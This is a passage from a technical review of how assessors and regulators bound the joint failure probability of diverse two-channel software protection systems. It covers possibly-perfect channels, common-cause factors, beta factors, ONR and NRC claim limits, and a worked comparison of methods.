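3. If pA and pnpB are known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A fails on this demand. The combination therefore has probability pA × pnpB.

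This gives:

joint pfd ≤ pA × pnpB

The third step does not work for two channels that both contain faults, because whether B fails depends on the demand, and a demand that is hard for A may also be hard for B. B's imperfection, however, was settled when its developers finished it. It does not vary over the demands, so it has no covariance with A's failures.

The second step makes the bound conservative. If an imperfect B handles 99% of the demands on which A fails, the bound is a hundred times too high.

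The bound is an average over the programs that B's development process might have produced, a proportion pnpB of which are imperfect. If pA is 10⁻³ and pnpB is 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵. The actual pair has a 99% chance of a joint pfd of zero and a 1% chance of one up to 10⁻³. Over a long service life, this is better than a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁵. In 10,000 demands, the pair has at most a 1% chance of failing at least once, compared with 9.5% for a system with a pfd of 10⁻⁵.

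### Shared doubts about the two channels

An assessor does not know pA or pnpB exactly, and the assessor's beliefs about them may be linked for the same reasons as with two fallible channels. If PA and PB are the assessor's mean values for pA and pnpB, the mean of pA × pnpB is PA × PB plus the covariance between the two beliefs. Multiplying the means omits this covariance, just as multiplying two channel pfds omits one.

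Littlewood and Rushby's remedy is to set aside a probability, *C*, for faults common to both channels. They assume that if there is such a fault, A always fails and B is certainly imperfect. Slightly simplified, the bound becomes:

joint pfd ≤ *C* + PA × PB

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for PA and 10⁻² for PB, which gives a total of 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of it from *C*. Improving both PA and PB to 10⁻⁴ would only lower the total to just over 10⁻⁵. They think the probability of a common fault could plausibly be as low as 10⁻⁷. However, they borrow the higher value of 10⁻⁵ from regulators' claim limits so that *C* also covers any remaining link between the assessor's beliefs.

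They justify this by arguing that only two things could link the beliefs. The first is that some demands are harder than others, which they say does not matter because A's trouble with certain demands is no reason to doubt a proof that covers every demand. The second is a cause common to both channels, such as a shared sensor or a misread requirement, which *C* is meant to cover.

This may well identify the right sources of dependence, but it does not show that a *C* of 10⁻⁵ is large enough. The bound is safe only if *C* is at least as large as the covariance between the beliefs. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the developers understood the plant, in which case pA is 10⁻⁴ and pnpB is 10⁻³. If they misunderstood it, pA is 10⁻² and pnpB is 0.5. The mean of the product is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, but the formula with a *C* of 10⁻⁵ gives only 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Setting *C* to the 1% chance of a misunderstanding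 would be safe, but would make the bound about 200 times the mean.

An assessor can check a value of *C* without knowing how the beliefs are linked, because their covariance cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. For means of 10⁻³ and 10⁻², a *C* of 10⁻⁵ is enough if neither standard deviation is larger than its mean. A small chance of a much worse value breaks this condition, as in the example with the misunderstood plant, where the standard deviations are about five and eight times the means. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that *C* mixes real common causes with linked beliefs, and call for further research on separating them.

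### When the assessor also learns from channel records

Popov examined what happens if an assessor builds the same assumptions into a prior and updates it with the recorded outcome of each channel. Suppose A fails on one test demand and B handles it. Under this prior, an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so the assessor becomes certain from this one demand that B is perfect and the system will never fail.

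The assumption is pessimistic for predicting failures but very optimistic for learning from them. If an imperfect B would handle nine in ten of A's failures, seeing it handle one lowers pnpB only from 1% to 0.9%. An assessor can avoid the problem by using the assumption only in the final bound.

If channel B ever fails, it is not fault-free, and an assessor can then claim no more reliability for the pair than for channel A alone. Black-box inference would not reveal B's failure if A acted correctly on the same demand, because the system as a whole would not have failed.

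Popov also proves that independent beliefs about the two channels may become dependent after failure-free tests. Suppose A's pfd is equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or 9 × 10⁻³. Independently, B is equally likely to be perfect or to fail on 1% of demands, including all those on which A fails. After 100 tests in which neither channel fails, the probability that B is imperfect is 27% if A's pfd is 10⁻⁴ and 47% if it is 9 × 10⁻³. The mean of the product is now 37% higher than the product of the means.

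### Bounds from separate beliefs about each channel

In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, a companion to their paper on dependence between fallible channels, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) ask the assessor only for separate beliefs about pA and pnpB. The assessor states a limit for each and a doubt about each limit, but does not have to say how the doubts are related.

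Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that pnpB is below 10⁻². In the worst case, the two 5% doubts coincide. The stated beliefs do not restrict how bad things are in that 5%, so the calculation has to assume that A always fails and B is imperfect. The mean is then:

0.95 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.05

Two strong claims have produced a bound of one failure in twenty demands. In general, if the limits are *a* for pA and *b* for pnpB, and the doubts are *d*A and *d*B with *d*A the smaller, the bound is:

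*ab*(1 − *d*B) + *a* · *d*B + (1 − *a*) · *d*A

If *d*B is smaller, the two channels swap places in the formula. Two of the paper's three numerical results do not match its formulas.

| Beliefs | Printed bound | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 95% that pA < 10⁻⁵, 95% that pnpB < 10⁻² | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 99% that pA < 10⁻³, 99.9% that pnpB < 0.1 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |
| As in the top row, and certain that pA ≤ 10⁻³ and pnpB ≤ 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

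The printed figure in the middle row is too low. It appears to leave out the 0.9% chance that pA exceeds its limit while pnpB does not, which adds 0.009 × 0.1, or 9 × 10⁻⁴. The printed figure in the bottom row is too high because it includes the worst case twice. With the extra certainty, the product is at most 10⁻⁴ in the doubtful 5%, which adds at most 5 × 10⁻⁶.

The ceilings in the bottom row improve the bound by a factor of about ten thousand, but only if the assessor is certain of them. A one-in-a-thousand chance that both are wrong could add 10⁻³ to the bound.

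An assessor who can state means and standard deviations can get a much better bound. Littlewood and Povyakalo show that adding one standard deviation to each mean and then multiplying the results is conservative. This justifies a version of the engineers' argument that pessimistic figures make up for dependence, though here the dependence is between beliefs. If each standard deviation is at most four times its mean, their simplified formula gives a bound of 25 times the product of the means, and their more exact formula gives a bound of 17 times the product.

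Making no assumption about how the beliefs are linked raises the bound even less when the beliefs are not widely spread. In one example, the assessor gives complete distributions with means of 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ for pA and 4.7 × 10⁻³ for pnpB. Independent beliefs would give 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, and the safe bound is 3.75 × 10⁻⁶. The figure of 0.05 therefore comes mostly from leaving the worst values unspecified, not from ignoring how the beliefs are linked.

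### Multiplying the claims and adding the doubts

Littlewood and Povyakalo also give a rule for confidence bounds, which is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. With 5% doubt about each of the limits 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², the assessor can be at least 90% confident that pA × pnpB is below 10⁻⁷.

This rule is easy to misread, because pA × pnpB is an average over the programs that B's process might have produced. If pA were known to be exactly 10⁻³ and pnpB exactly 10⁻², the rule would give complete confidence in 10⁻⁵, but the actual pair would still have a 1% chance of a joint pfd as high as 10⁻³.

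Under the same beliefs, the chance that B is imperfect is at most 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05, or about 6%. The assessor can therefore be 94% confident, without using any figure for A, that the actual pair will never fail because of a design fault.

### A theorem that fails

Another of Littlewood and Povyakalo's theorems appears to give a low mean without any ceilings. It applies if the assessor is certain that the mean of each parameter is no higher than the stated limit. The bound is the product of the limits divided by the square root of the product of the doubts. For the beliefs in the top row of the table, this is 10⁻⁷ / 0.05, or 2 × 10⁻⁶.

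The theorem is false, as this distribution shows:

- With probability 9 × 10⁻⁶, pA and pnpB both equal 1.
- With probability just under 5%, both are slightly above their limits of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻².
- Otherwise both are zero.

Each parameter exceeds its limit with probability 5%, as required. The means of pA (about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶) and pnpB (about 5 × 10⁻⁴) are both below their limits, but the mean of the product is at least 9 × 10⁻⁶, which is 4.5 times the supposed bound.

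The appendix adds no condition that would exclude this case. Its proof replaces each distribution with one that has only two possible values, and implicitly assumes that the lower value is not negative. In this example, the lower value for pA would be negative.

Zhao and colleagues later used a different inequality, which is valid but gives a bound of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ for the same beliefs. Ignoring B gives a bound thirty times smaller, because the joint pfd cannot exceed pA and the mean of pA is at most 10⁻⁵. The counterexample comes close to 10⁻⁵, so these beliefs justify almost no credit for B.

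### Channels that are almost perfect

Testing cannot distinguish a perfect channel from one that fails once in a billion demands. Zhao and colleagues therefore call a channel *quasi-perfect* if its pfd is at most some very small value, ε. If B is quasi-perfect, the joint pfd is at most ε, and if it is not, they again assume that B fails whenever A does. Writing pnq for the probability that B is not quasi-perfect:

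joint pfd ≤ ε × (1 − pnq) + pA × pnq

Setting ε to zero gives Littlewood and Rushby's bound. How small ε must be depends on the claim. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a reactor channel that receives two demands a year for 50 years. With an ε of 10⁻⁴, the channel has a 99% chance of never failing in that time. But the bound on the joint pfd would then also be about 10⁻⁴, so claiming 10⁻⁵ requires a much smaller ε.

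Enough testing can establish quasi-perfection but not strict perfection, because in the worst case the imperfect programs have pfds so close to zero that no amount of testing would expose them. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference with an ε of 10⁻⁶ and two alternative assumptions about B's development process. The first is that at least 22% of its programs are perfect, the share that never failed in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the second is that at least 90% are.

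| Failure-free tests of B | Worst-case pnq, 22% perfect | Worst-case pnq, 90% perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 74% | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 0.014% | 0.00013% |

The large improvement comes only when the number of tests is well above 1/ε, which here is a million. By then, channel A adds little to the claim. After 10 million tests, and with 95% confidence that pA is below 10⁻⁴, the method gives a joint pfd of about 10⁻⁶ at 85% confidence. For B alone, the standard formula for failure-free tests gives 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ at the same confidence.

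After 100,000 tests, the standard formula gives 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ for B alone. The method gives 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ for the pair if 22% of programs are perfect, which is worse, and 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ if 90% are, which is better. With a feasible number of tests, the method therefore helps only an assessor who already has good reason to think B is perfect.

### Evidence for a value of pnp

Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a channel whose developers have verified it thoroughly. They admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities, so they use the cautious 10⁻² in their example. The strongest evidence would be a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that the program meets its specification. But a proof about the algorithm does not rule out mistakes in the code that runs, and even a proof about that code could rest on a misunderstanding of how a sensor behaves.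 The assessor also has to allow for errors in the verification tools.

Failure-free tests give the strongest evidence that B is perfect when an imperfect B would fail fairly often. Suppose an assessor gives B a 10% chance of being imperfect and is sure that an imperfect B would have a pfd of at least 10⁻³. After 4,600 failure-free tests, that chance drops to about 0.1%. If an imperfect B might have a pfd of 10⁻⁷, the same tests would barely change the assessor's initial 10%.

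Tests of the pair can be even less informative about B. If an imperfect B would fail on exactly the same demands as A, a run in which neither channel fails is equally likely whether B is perfect or not. In this extreme case, such a run leaves the probability that B is perfect unchanged, although Popov states that it always increases this probability.

Doubt about whether the tests are independent also limits how confident the assessor can become that the channel is perfect. In Salako and Zhao's worst case, an assessor who starts with a 90% belief in perfection can reach 99% only if their initial doubt about repeated tests was below about 0.9%.

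*Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao and colleagues, 2018) proposes another possible source of evidence, the development process's record as shown by operating experience with similar earlier systems. To be 95% confident that pnp is below 1%, an assessor would need 299 earlier products of the same process, all of them perfect. The assessor also cannot observe perfection directly, and a failure-free record is weak evidence of it if the plant has placed few demands on the system.

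### When the specification is wrong

A program that has been proved to meet its specification can still fail dangerously if the specification is wrong, so Littlewood and Rushby do not consider a program perfect just because it has a valid proof. The pnp is at most the chance that the specification is wrong plus the chance that the program does not meet it. If these are 1% and 0.01%, further work on the proof can hardly lower the pnp, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that the specification is wrong.

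It is worse if A's developers worked from the same mistaken idea. Both channels may then fail on the same demands. *C* has to cover this, but it is calculated as if the mistake affected every demand, which is usually far too pessimistic. A 1% chance of a shared mistake that affects one demand in a thousand adds 10⁻⁵ to the mean joint pfd, which is half of Littlewood and Rushby's total of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Tests will not reveal the mistake if the testers use the same specification to decide which responses are correct.

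Littlewood and Rushby recommend deriving B's specification directly from the safety case instead of from the detailed software requirements. A short statement of what must never happen is easier to check and less likely to repeat a mistake from A's requirements.

### Monitors and false alarms

The same reasoning applies to systems that have to keep working, such as those on aircraft. In a *monitored architecture*, a complex operational channel does all the work, and a simple monitor raises an alarm if that channel violates a safety condition. Another system or the crew then takes over. The operational channel does not wait for demands, so Littlewood and Rushby use failure rates instead of pfds:

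rate of undetected failures ≤ M₁ + operational channel's failure rate × monitor's pnp

M₁ covers failures of anything the two channels share, such as sensors. If the operational channel fails once in a million hours and the monitor has a pnp of 10⁻³, the second term is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The monitor can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. A second channel in a reactor protection system brings a similar risk of unnecessary trips. Real demands are rare, but a false alarm can happen at any time. Its rate has a similar bound:

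rate of false alarms ≤ M₂ + false-alarm rate of an imperfect monitor × monitor's pnp for false alarms

M₂ again covers shared equipment. The pnp here is the chance that the monitor has a fault that can cause false alarms, which may differ from the chance that it has a fault that can make it miss a failure. Littlewood and Rushby think this pnp might have to be as low as 10⁻⁶ if false alarms are dangerous. But about 10⁻³ may be enough if testing shows that even an imperfect monitor would raise false alarms at a rate of only about 10⁻³.

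Trying to prevent false alarms can disable the monitor. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one judged healthier was in charge, but a fault prevented it from sending its commands. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers did this to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem earlier. A false alarm would only have led the crew to check the fuel system.

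Even a monitor with no faults can do harm if it checks the wrong condition. In May 1997, an American Airlines A300 stalled several times. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they tried to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, so a lower pnp would not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby concluded that a monitor was probably the wrong solution there, and suggested alternatives such as a more fault-tolerant data connection.

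## How much credit regulators and standards allow

An assessor can calculate a bound by any of these methods, but a regulator decides how much credit to allow for it. Some official texts set a *claim limit*, the lowest failure probability that a regulator will let an assessor claim for a kind of system, whatever the calculation gives. Others use a *beta factor*, a fixed share of each channel's failures that the analyst assumes will affect both channels. Others require diversity but give no number for it.

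### Claim limits in the United Kingdom

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes two limits that affect a two-channel system. One covers failures where a single cause defeats several redundant or diverse parts. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014, last revised January 2020) tells inspectors that claims should generally be no lower than one such failure in 100,000 demands (10⁻⁵). ONR judges this to be the best figure that current data and analysis could support for a simple system. For a complex or novel system, the figure may have to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³.

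The other limit applies to single systems that contain software. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (Issue 7, 2023), sets it at 10⁻⁴ for the most important class of system and higher for the rest.

| Class of system | Claim ONR initially expects | Best claim with a stronger case |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the main protection against serious accidents | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
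| 3 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

To claim these figures, the applicant has to show that the developers worked to a high standard and that an independent team has searched the finished software for faults. The figures should hold with 95% to 99% confidence. For the model of overall plant risk, ONR accepts best estimates at 50% confidence, and these may be below 10⁻⁴ in some circumstances. For example, a system that passes 46,000 tests has a bound of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence, but 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ at 50%.

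Neither limit settles whether an applicant may multiply the figures for two systems. For two complex computer-based systems, ONR considers this an open question "despite significant research", and cites Littlewood and Povyakalo's paper on doubt about dependence as part of that research. If a plant needs better than 10⁻⁴, ONR expects the second system to be simple hardware, but it may accept two computer-based systems after a special review of the science, the precedents and every factor that could make both fail. Engineers who multiply 10⁻⁴ by 10⁻², as in the licensing case that Littlewood and Povyakalo describe, would face this review. ONR does not state what combined figure it could accept afterwards.

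ONR is revising these rules and opened a consultation on new principles on 27 July 2026. The draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), has no figure of 10⁻⁵ in its principle on common-cause failure. Under that principle, high reliability claims are credible only if the design includes measures such as diversity and physical separation. ONR may not have abandoned the limit, because ONR (2026) explains that the revision separates the main expectations from detailed guidance. The draft also allows designers to use diverse systems to reduce the reliability that each must achieve, if they can show that the systems share no systematic faults. ONR (2026) planned to publish the final version in December 2026, when its guide on computer-based systems is also due for review.

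### What Sizewell B and the UK EPR claimed

At Sizewell B, the two protection systems together had to achieve a pfd of 10⁻⁷. According to ONR, the case typically combined 10⁻³ for the primary system with 10⁻⁴ for the secondary, and relied on the secondary being simple hardware. From these two figures alone, an assessor could have claimed only 10⁻⁴ for the pair, and the remaining factor of a thousand came from treating the systems as independent.

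The combined Sizewell B figure is also a hundred times lower than ONR's present limit of 10⁻⁵ for common causes. The two are compatible because ONR's remedy is to provide at least two independent safety measures where that limit prevents a system from being reliable enough. But the case then depends heavily on their independence. If a single cause defeated both systems on one demand in a million, the joint pfd would be at least ten times the Sizewell B figure.

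Zhao and colleagues report a still lower claim for the UK EPR, a pfd of 10⁻⁹ for its combined control and instrumentation safety systems. They cite a 2011 document from the Health and Safety Executive, which then included the nuclear inspectorate. Two computer-based systems at ONR's limit of 10⁻⁴ would give only 10⁻⁸, even if they failed independently. Reaching 10⁻⁹ therefore requires a third system or a very reliable one without software. The total probability of causes that could defeat every system at once must also be below 10⁻⁹ per demand.

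The regulators objected mainly to the architecture. In November 2009, the British, French and Finnish regulators said in a joint statement that the original EPR design did not keep its control and safety systems independent enough, because the two were heavily interconnected. EDF and AREVA added a non-computerised safety system to the UK design, which ONR accepted in December 2012. The joint statement did not concern the figure of 10⁻⁹, and ONR's acceptance of the whole design does not show that it endorsed that figure.

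### The beta factor

In the beta factor model, a share β of each channel's failures has a cause that defeats both channels, and the rest occur independently. For two channels that each have a pfd of *p*:

joint pfd = β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²

With a *p* of 10⁻³ and a β of 5%, the common-cause part is 0.05 × 10⁻³, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. The independent part is (0.95 × 10⁻³)², or about 9 × 10⁻⁷. The total is 5.09 × 10⁻⁵, and 98% of it comes from common causes.

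| β | Joint pfd if each channel has 10⁻³ | Joint pfd if each channel has 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

For reliable channels, a β of 5% makes the pair about 20 times more reliable than one channel, however reliable each channel is. Van der Meulen found a similar pattern in his more reliable contest programs, where the gain stayed near 100. This gives some support for using a fixed β, but not for any particular value in a protection system.

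The best-known official source of beta factors is IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023) still uses the 2010 edition. In Part 6 of that edition, analysts estimate β by answering a questionnaire about matters such as separation, diversity and staff training. For two channels, the result is between 0.5% and 5% for the logic and between 1% and 10% for sensors and actuators.

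These values apply to hardware failures. Two copies of one program share every design fault, so their β for such faults is 100%. The standard gives no β for two different programs. Instead, it recommends software development techniques for each of four safety integrity levels (SILs). The highest, SIL 4, corresponds to pfds between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, but following the techniques does not show that a program has achieved a pfd in that range.

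The model also suits equal channels better than unequal ones. If A has a pfd of 10⁻⁴ and B has 10⁻², 5% of B's pfd is 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is too high because the joint pfd cannot exceed A's. The analyst has to choose another base for the percentage, such as A's pfd or an average of the two, and this choice can change the result tenfold or more. IGEM, the British gas engineers' institution, notes that the basic model applies to simple one-out-of-two redundancy, so the formula needs adjusting for equipment with more than two channels.

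Analysts can estimate a beta factor from service records. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) derives values for particular kinds of equipment in the petroleum industry from operational experience. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026) analyses operating records for digital systems in American nuclear plants for the same purpose. A review of event reports by Liu and Ma's laboratory found enough information to classify failures, but also a need for better records of demands and running hours, which analysts need to estimate a pfd. Estimating β requires only the share of failures that had a common cause, but the estimated share will be too high if plants report joint failures more reliably than failures of one channel.

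### Diversity required without a number

Benner and Arndt's *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure* reports that staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended treating a common-cause failure of digital systems as possible but unlikely, and requiring plants to have a way of coping with it. The Commission adopted a policy along these lines in 1993. An applicant assumes that the shared software has failed and shows that the plant can still cope, so the applicant doesn't need a joint pfd.

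On 25 May 2023, NRC commissioners approved a policy revision that lets applicants use risk estimates to justify how much diversity they provide. Applicants must still analyse each common-cause failure they identify in their assessment. NRC staff require a diverse means of protection if the failure matters to risk and the applicant cannot show that other measures deal with it adequately. The control room must also have displays and manual controls, not necessarily hard-wired, that the same failure is unlikely to disable, unless the applicant can justify an equally safe alternative.

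NRC staff implemented the new policy in Revision 9 of their review guidance, from May 2024, which distinguishes between common-cause failures that stop a system from acting and those that make it act needlessly. A joint probability of failure on demand (pfd) covers only the first kind. In March 2026, the NRC released drafts of *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*. It had also proposed to adopt the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, a standard for nuclear safety systems, and took comments on the proposal until 17 February.

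European regulators began writing a common position on safety-critical software in 1994. Eleven organisations from nine countries, now including Canada, China and South Korea, produced the latest version, *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026). This revision updated seven chapters, but not those on diversity and reliability. NRC staff have republished the 2022 revision as a technical reference, although the agency is not a member of the task force.

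Under the position, regulators are to treat any claim below 10⁻⁴ for a single software-based system with "extreme caution". Designers must use diversity where they need it to protect against common-cause failures, and must justify their decision whether or not they use it. If they do, the channels must respond to different physical variables or perform different functions whenever possible. The task force lists fifteen kinds of diversity, including separate teams and different tools, operating systems and verification methods.

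But the task force gives no formula for the reliability of the combined systems. It knows of no precise method that guarantees independence, and recommends that the target for a combination of systems be "demonstrably conservative". It also rules out combining weak systems to support a strong claim, for example by using four systems with pfds of 10⁻¹ in place of one with 10⁻⁴. If one demand in a hundred is hard enough to make all four fail, their joint pfd is at least 10⁻², a hundred times the claimed 10⁻⁴.

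### Scores for diversity

A regulator who requires diversity has to decide how much is enough, and some schemes are meant to measure it. The best known is in NUREG/CR-7007, a report that Oak Ridge National Laboratory prepared for the NRC in 2010. The laboratory surveyed how other industries and nuclear plants in several countries had used diversity. It sorted the differences between two systems into seven categories, including design, manufacturer, function, input signals and development process. A spreadsheet weights and adds up the differences, and the analyst compares the total with the scores of the surveyed systems.

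The weights come from expert ranking and from how often existing systems used each kind of difference, not from measured rates of joint failure. A high score therefore means that a pair resembles or exceeds accepted practice. A pair that scores 1.2 may not have a lower joint pfd than one that scores 0.8, and if it does, the scores cannot be used to calculate how much lower.

These scoring schemes give credit for programming the channels in different languages, which is also on the task force's list, but van der Meulen and Revilla found in experiments that it helped only a little. The IEC 61508 questionnaire goes further and converts its score into a beta factor, though its points also rest largely on engineering judgement. Calibrating any of these schemes would require scoring many pairs of channels and counting how often both channels in a pair failed together. The task force acknowledges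 that most of its guidance on choosing differences is engineering judgement, and that giving it more scientific support is an open research question.

### Causes common to both channels

Part of the difficulty is that many shared causes lie outside the two programs. The most obvious is a mistake in the requirements that both teams received. Others enter through equipment or later work on the plant:

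- Many modern sensors contain software. If both channels use the same model, the task force warns, they have a program in common even if everything else differs.
- Two different applications may run on the same operating system or come from the same compiler.
- Two channels may depend on one communication link, power supply or cooling system.
- One maintenance team can make the same error on both channels, and a large fire or flood can disable both.

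A single part shared by both channels can cancel almost all the benefit of diversity. Suppose each channel has a pfd of 10⁻³ and the channels fail independently, except that both use a sensor whose software misreads one accident in 10,000. The joint pfd is then about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁶. If better programming reduced each channel's own pfd to 10⁻⁴, the joint pfd would still be about 10⁻⁴.

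Using different variables in the two channels can remove the shared sensor and may expose a mistake that affects only one variable. It does not help if the analysts who defined the accidents left out an accident, because neither channel's requirements nor the tests would cover it. The task force therefore requires a specific analysis of everything the channels have in common, including tools and verification methods. This analysis reduces the number of shared causes, but it covers only the causes someone thinks of.

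### Whether the limits are arbitrary

Critics of claim limits can point out that 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ are round numbers that nobody derived from failure data. A limit also treats unequal designs alike. If a regulator allows nothing below 10⁻⁵ for common causes, a developer who improves both channels from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ gains no credit, although the product of the two figures falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸. ONR can also allow only 10⁻⁴ for a system built to SIL 4, which nominally extends to 10⁻⁵.

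Caution can also distort decisions elsewhere in the plant. Research published by ONR found a lack of guidance on best-estimate figures for software. Without such figures, software failures can artificially dominate a risk model that uses best estimates for almost everything else, and the operator may then spend money on the wrong improvement. In a related argument against mandatory diversity, the American nuclear industry says that a second, different system adds complexity and cost, and that modern hazard analysis, already used in aviation and other industries, can deal with many common causes directly. The NRC accepted part of this argument in 2023. According to the industry's trade association, NEI (2021), the review guidance before that change already offered three ways to remove a common-cause hazard from further consideration, including diversity.

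Defenders of a limit reply that it allows for doubts the calculation leaves out, about the specification, the sensors or the analysis itself. As with possibly perfect channels, a 1% chance of a shared mistake that affects one demand in a thousand adds 10⁻⁵ to the mean joint pfd, however low the calculated figure is.

This justifies a limit, but not the same one for every team. A team with a 10% chance of such a mistake would need a limit of 10⁻⁴, and a team with a 0.1% chance could justify 10⁻⁶. A fixed limit between the two is too generous for the first team and too strict for the second. The 10⁻⁴ limit for a single system also has a practical basis, because it is close to the best that feasible testing can demonstrate. The 10⁻⁵ limit for common causes has no comparable support, and ONR presents it as a judgement.

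Both of ONR's limits could change in principle. In its 2014 principles, ONR says it would consider a better figure for common causes in exceptional circumstances, if good data and advances in analysis supported a strong case. The task force likewise recommends reviewing its position on diverse systems as research progresses. But applicants have no breakdown of the limit into the separate doubts it covers, so they cannot tell whether a better specification review, different sensors or more testing would justify a lower figure. An applicant who removes a real source of doubt also has no way to show how far the limit should fall.

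### Requiring differences without knowing their benefit

A regulator can reasonably require diversity even without giving it numerical credit in a reliability claim. An assessor needs evidence about the finished pair, but a developer starting a project only has to decide what to spend money on. Popov and colleagues point out that a rough expectation of the benefit may be enough for that decision. A technique that works in 99 projects out of 100 may be worth its cost, even though nobody can say beforehand whether a particular project will be the exception. ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, "highly" recommends diverse design for detecting errors in software at its most demanding level.

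Popov and colleagues go further and defend forced diversity. They show that making the teams use different methods protects against the worst outcomes when nobody knows which method will produce the more reliable channel. A simple calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose one development method has a 2% chance of producing a channel that misses its required pfd, and another has a 20% chance. The pair misses that figure only if both channels do, so if the projects' outcomes are independent, the choices compare as follows:

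| Methods for the two channels | Chance that both channels miss the figure |
|---|---|
| The better method twice | 0.04% |
| One of each | 0.4% |
| The worse method twice | 4% |

A developer who knew which method was better might use it for both channels. One who had to guess would be equally likely to get 0.04% or 4%, an average of 2.02%. Using a different method for each channel reduces this to 0.4%. In general, if the two methods' single-channel chances are *a* and *b*, guessing gives an average of (*a*² + *b*²)/2 and mixing gives *ab*. The difference is (*a* − *b*)²/2, so mixing is never worse on average than guessing.

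The calculation leaves out a further possible benefit of using different methods, since two teams using the same method may be more likely to go wrong together. It also leaves out mistakes in shared requirements. It shows that forcing a difference does harm when one method is already known to be poor, because mixing the methods is then ten times worse than using the good one twice. The task force limits that harm by requiring the software in every diverse channel to be of the highest possible quality, so a developer cannot choose a weak method merely because it is different.

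## One system assessed by each method

Suppose a plant has a 1-out-of-2 system in which channel A has a pfd of 10⁻⁴ and channel B a pfd of 10⁻³. These are the best claims ONR accepts for single computer-based systems in its two most important classes. The pair has faced 10,000 representative demands, and at least one channel acted on each. The table shows the joint pfd each method gives, what the assessor has to believe to use it, and whether a claim limit of 10⁻⁵ would override the result.

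| Method | Joint pfd | Extra belief | Overridden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the two pfds | 10⁻⁷ | The channels fail independently | Yes |
| Better channel alone | 10⁻⁴ | None | No |
| Tests alone, mean | 10⁻⁴ | Before the tests, every pfd from 0 to 1 was equally likely | No |
| Tests alone, 99% bound | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | None | No |
| Doubt of 10%, before the tests | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 90% sure that the pair is not worse than independent | No, but only just |
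| Doubt of 10%, after the tests | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | The same | Yes |
| Demand classes | 10⁻⁶ | B's pfd is at most 0.01 in every class, and failures are independent within a class | Yes |
| B possibly perfect, pnp of 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 99% sure that B has no dangerous fault | Yes |
| The same, with *C* = 10⁻⁵ added | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | *C* is large enough to cover shared causes and linked beliefs | No |

The last two rows assume a different channel B. A channel with a pfd of 10⁻³ contains faults, so these rows replace that figure with a 1% chance that B contains any faults. Clear-box inference has no row because it needs a log of each channel's outcomes and a full prior for the three pfds.

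Testing only looks worse than relying on channel A alone because those two rows leave out the tests behind A's own figure. Suppose A passed 46,000 tests and B passed 4,600, all on separately drawn demands. Bishop and Povyakalo's result for separate channel tests lets the assessor add these to the 10,000 tests of the pair. The 99% bound then falls to 7.6 × 10⁻⁵, and the assessor needs no belief about how the channels' failures are related.

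Every uncertain figure except the 99% bound is a mean. With a doubt of 10%, the mean after the tests is 4.0 × 10⁻⁶, but the 99% bound is still 10⁻⁴, the same as for A alone. An assessor whose regulator asks for 99% confidence therefore gains nothing from the second channel here. Getting the bound below 10⁻⁴ would take about 24,000 failure-free tests of the pair. At the 50% confidence that ONR accepts for a model of plant risk, the 10,000 tests alone support a bound of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵.

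### Applying the same doubt to each method

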